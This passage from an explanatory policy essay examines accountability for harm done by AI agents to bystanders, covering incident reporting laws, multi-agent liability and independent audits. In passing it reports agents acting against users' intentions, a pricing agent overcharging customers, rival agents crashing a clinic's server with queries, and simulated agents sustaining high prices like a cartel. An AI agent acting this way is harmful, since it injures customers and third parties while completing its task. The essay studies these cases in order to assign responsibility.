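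Developers' reports have a similar gap. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in any system card, apart from some basic capability tests in Opus 5's. Lists of past incidents also leave out much of the harm to bystanders. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, so a pricing agent that overcharged customers as its user wanted would not qualify.

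State laws on AI incidents mainly cover disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Forty missed appointments or a local price cartel would fall far short of that threshold.

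Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will learn little about effects on bystanders unless the framework covers those effects.

An audit of one developer also can't cover what happens between companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, classifies systems by how much governance the agents share. A company can inspect all of its own agents, and a marketplace can set rules for every company that joins, but nobody has that authority on the open internet. In the clinic's case, the hosting company could contractually require its customers to identify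 their agents and keep logs, but it has no contract with the operators of agents that query the server from elsewhere.

### When several companies cause one loss

Suppose the crash costs the clinic $90,000. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents each shop from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't settle how the three shops, or the companies that built their agents, should divide the cost.

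Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains why older liability rules are also hard to apply when agents from several companies interact. Product liability can cover a manufacturer that builds a product from parts it chose, but an agent may pick other companies' agents while it works, so nobody designed the combination. An employer is liable for what an employee does under its authority, but a company may not even know which outside agents its own agent has used. The rule that lets courts hold several wrongdoers liable for one loss fits best, but a court needs to know what each agent contributed, and most systems don't record what agents pass to one another.

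Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers could presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. That could work for agents that delegate tasks to one another, but rival agents have no coordinator.

Courts have dealt with similar problems. In 1927 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for an entire loss after a fire it had started merged with another of unknown origin, although either fire alone would have done the damage. By that reasoning, a shop whose agent sent 600 queries a second couldn't escape liability by arguing that the other two shops' agents would have crashed the server anyway. In a 1948 California Supreme Court case, one of two careless hunters had shot a man who couldn't prove which of them did it, so the court required each hunter to show that he was not to blame.

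The injured man knew who the hunters were, but the clinic may be able to identify only one of the shops. In that case, it would recover $30,000 under proportional liability. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full $90,000 from that shop, which could then try to recover $60,000 from the others. Joint and several liability is hard on the shop, but the shop chose to enter the contest and is better placed than the clinic to find out who its rivals are.

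Better records would make either rule fairer. Srinivasan proposes that every handoff between agents should leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar record tracing the original data through to the action and its effects. But rivals rarely hand anything to one another, so the most useful log of a contest is the one on the system they share. The clinic's server could record which agent sent each query, if agents had to identify themselves.

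### Would liability make companies buy audits?

Suppose a company's agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing strangers a $1 million loss, and a $20,000 annual audit would halve that chance. The audit prevents an average of $25,000 of harm a year, but a company that isn't liable for the harm gains nothing from the audit. A fully liable company saves an average of $5,000 a year after paying for the audit. Insurers could strengthen the incentive by charging less for agents that have passed an audit.

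Some evidence suggests that agents respond to such costs. In Garra's simulations, the deductions for expected damages that lowered prices were large mainly while prices stayed high. They shrank as prices fell, so the agents could avoid the cost by charging less. But the simulated sellers incurred the cost almost immediately, whereas a real lawsuit can take years.

The incentive also depends on victims winning their cases. If they can prove who harmed them only three times in ten, the same audit saves the company only $7,500, so the company won't pay $20,000 for it. Few people will sue over small losses, such as €2 on a tank of petrol, though class actions sometimes help. Liability can also discourage audits, because a detailed log may become evidence against the company that kept it. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring logs and letting courts presume that any missing logs would have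 supported the victim's case.

A company that does buy an audit may also look for a lenient auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and many auditors reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could try the same arrangement for its AI audits.
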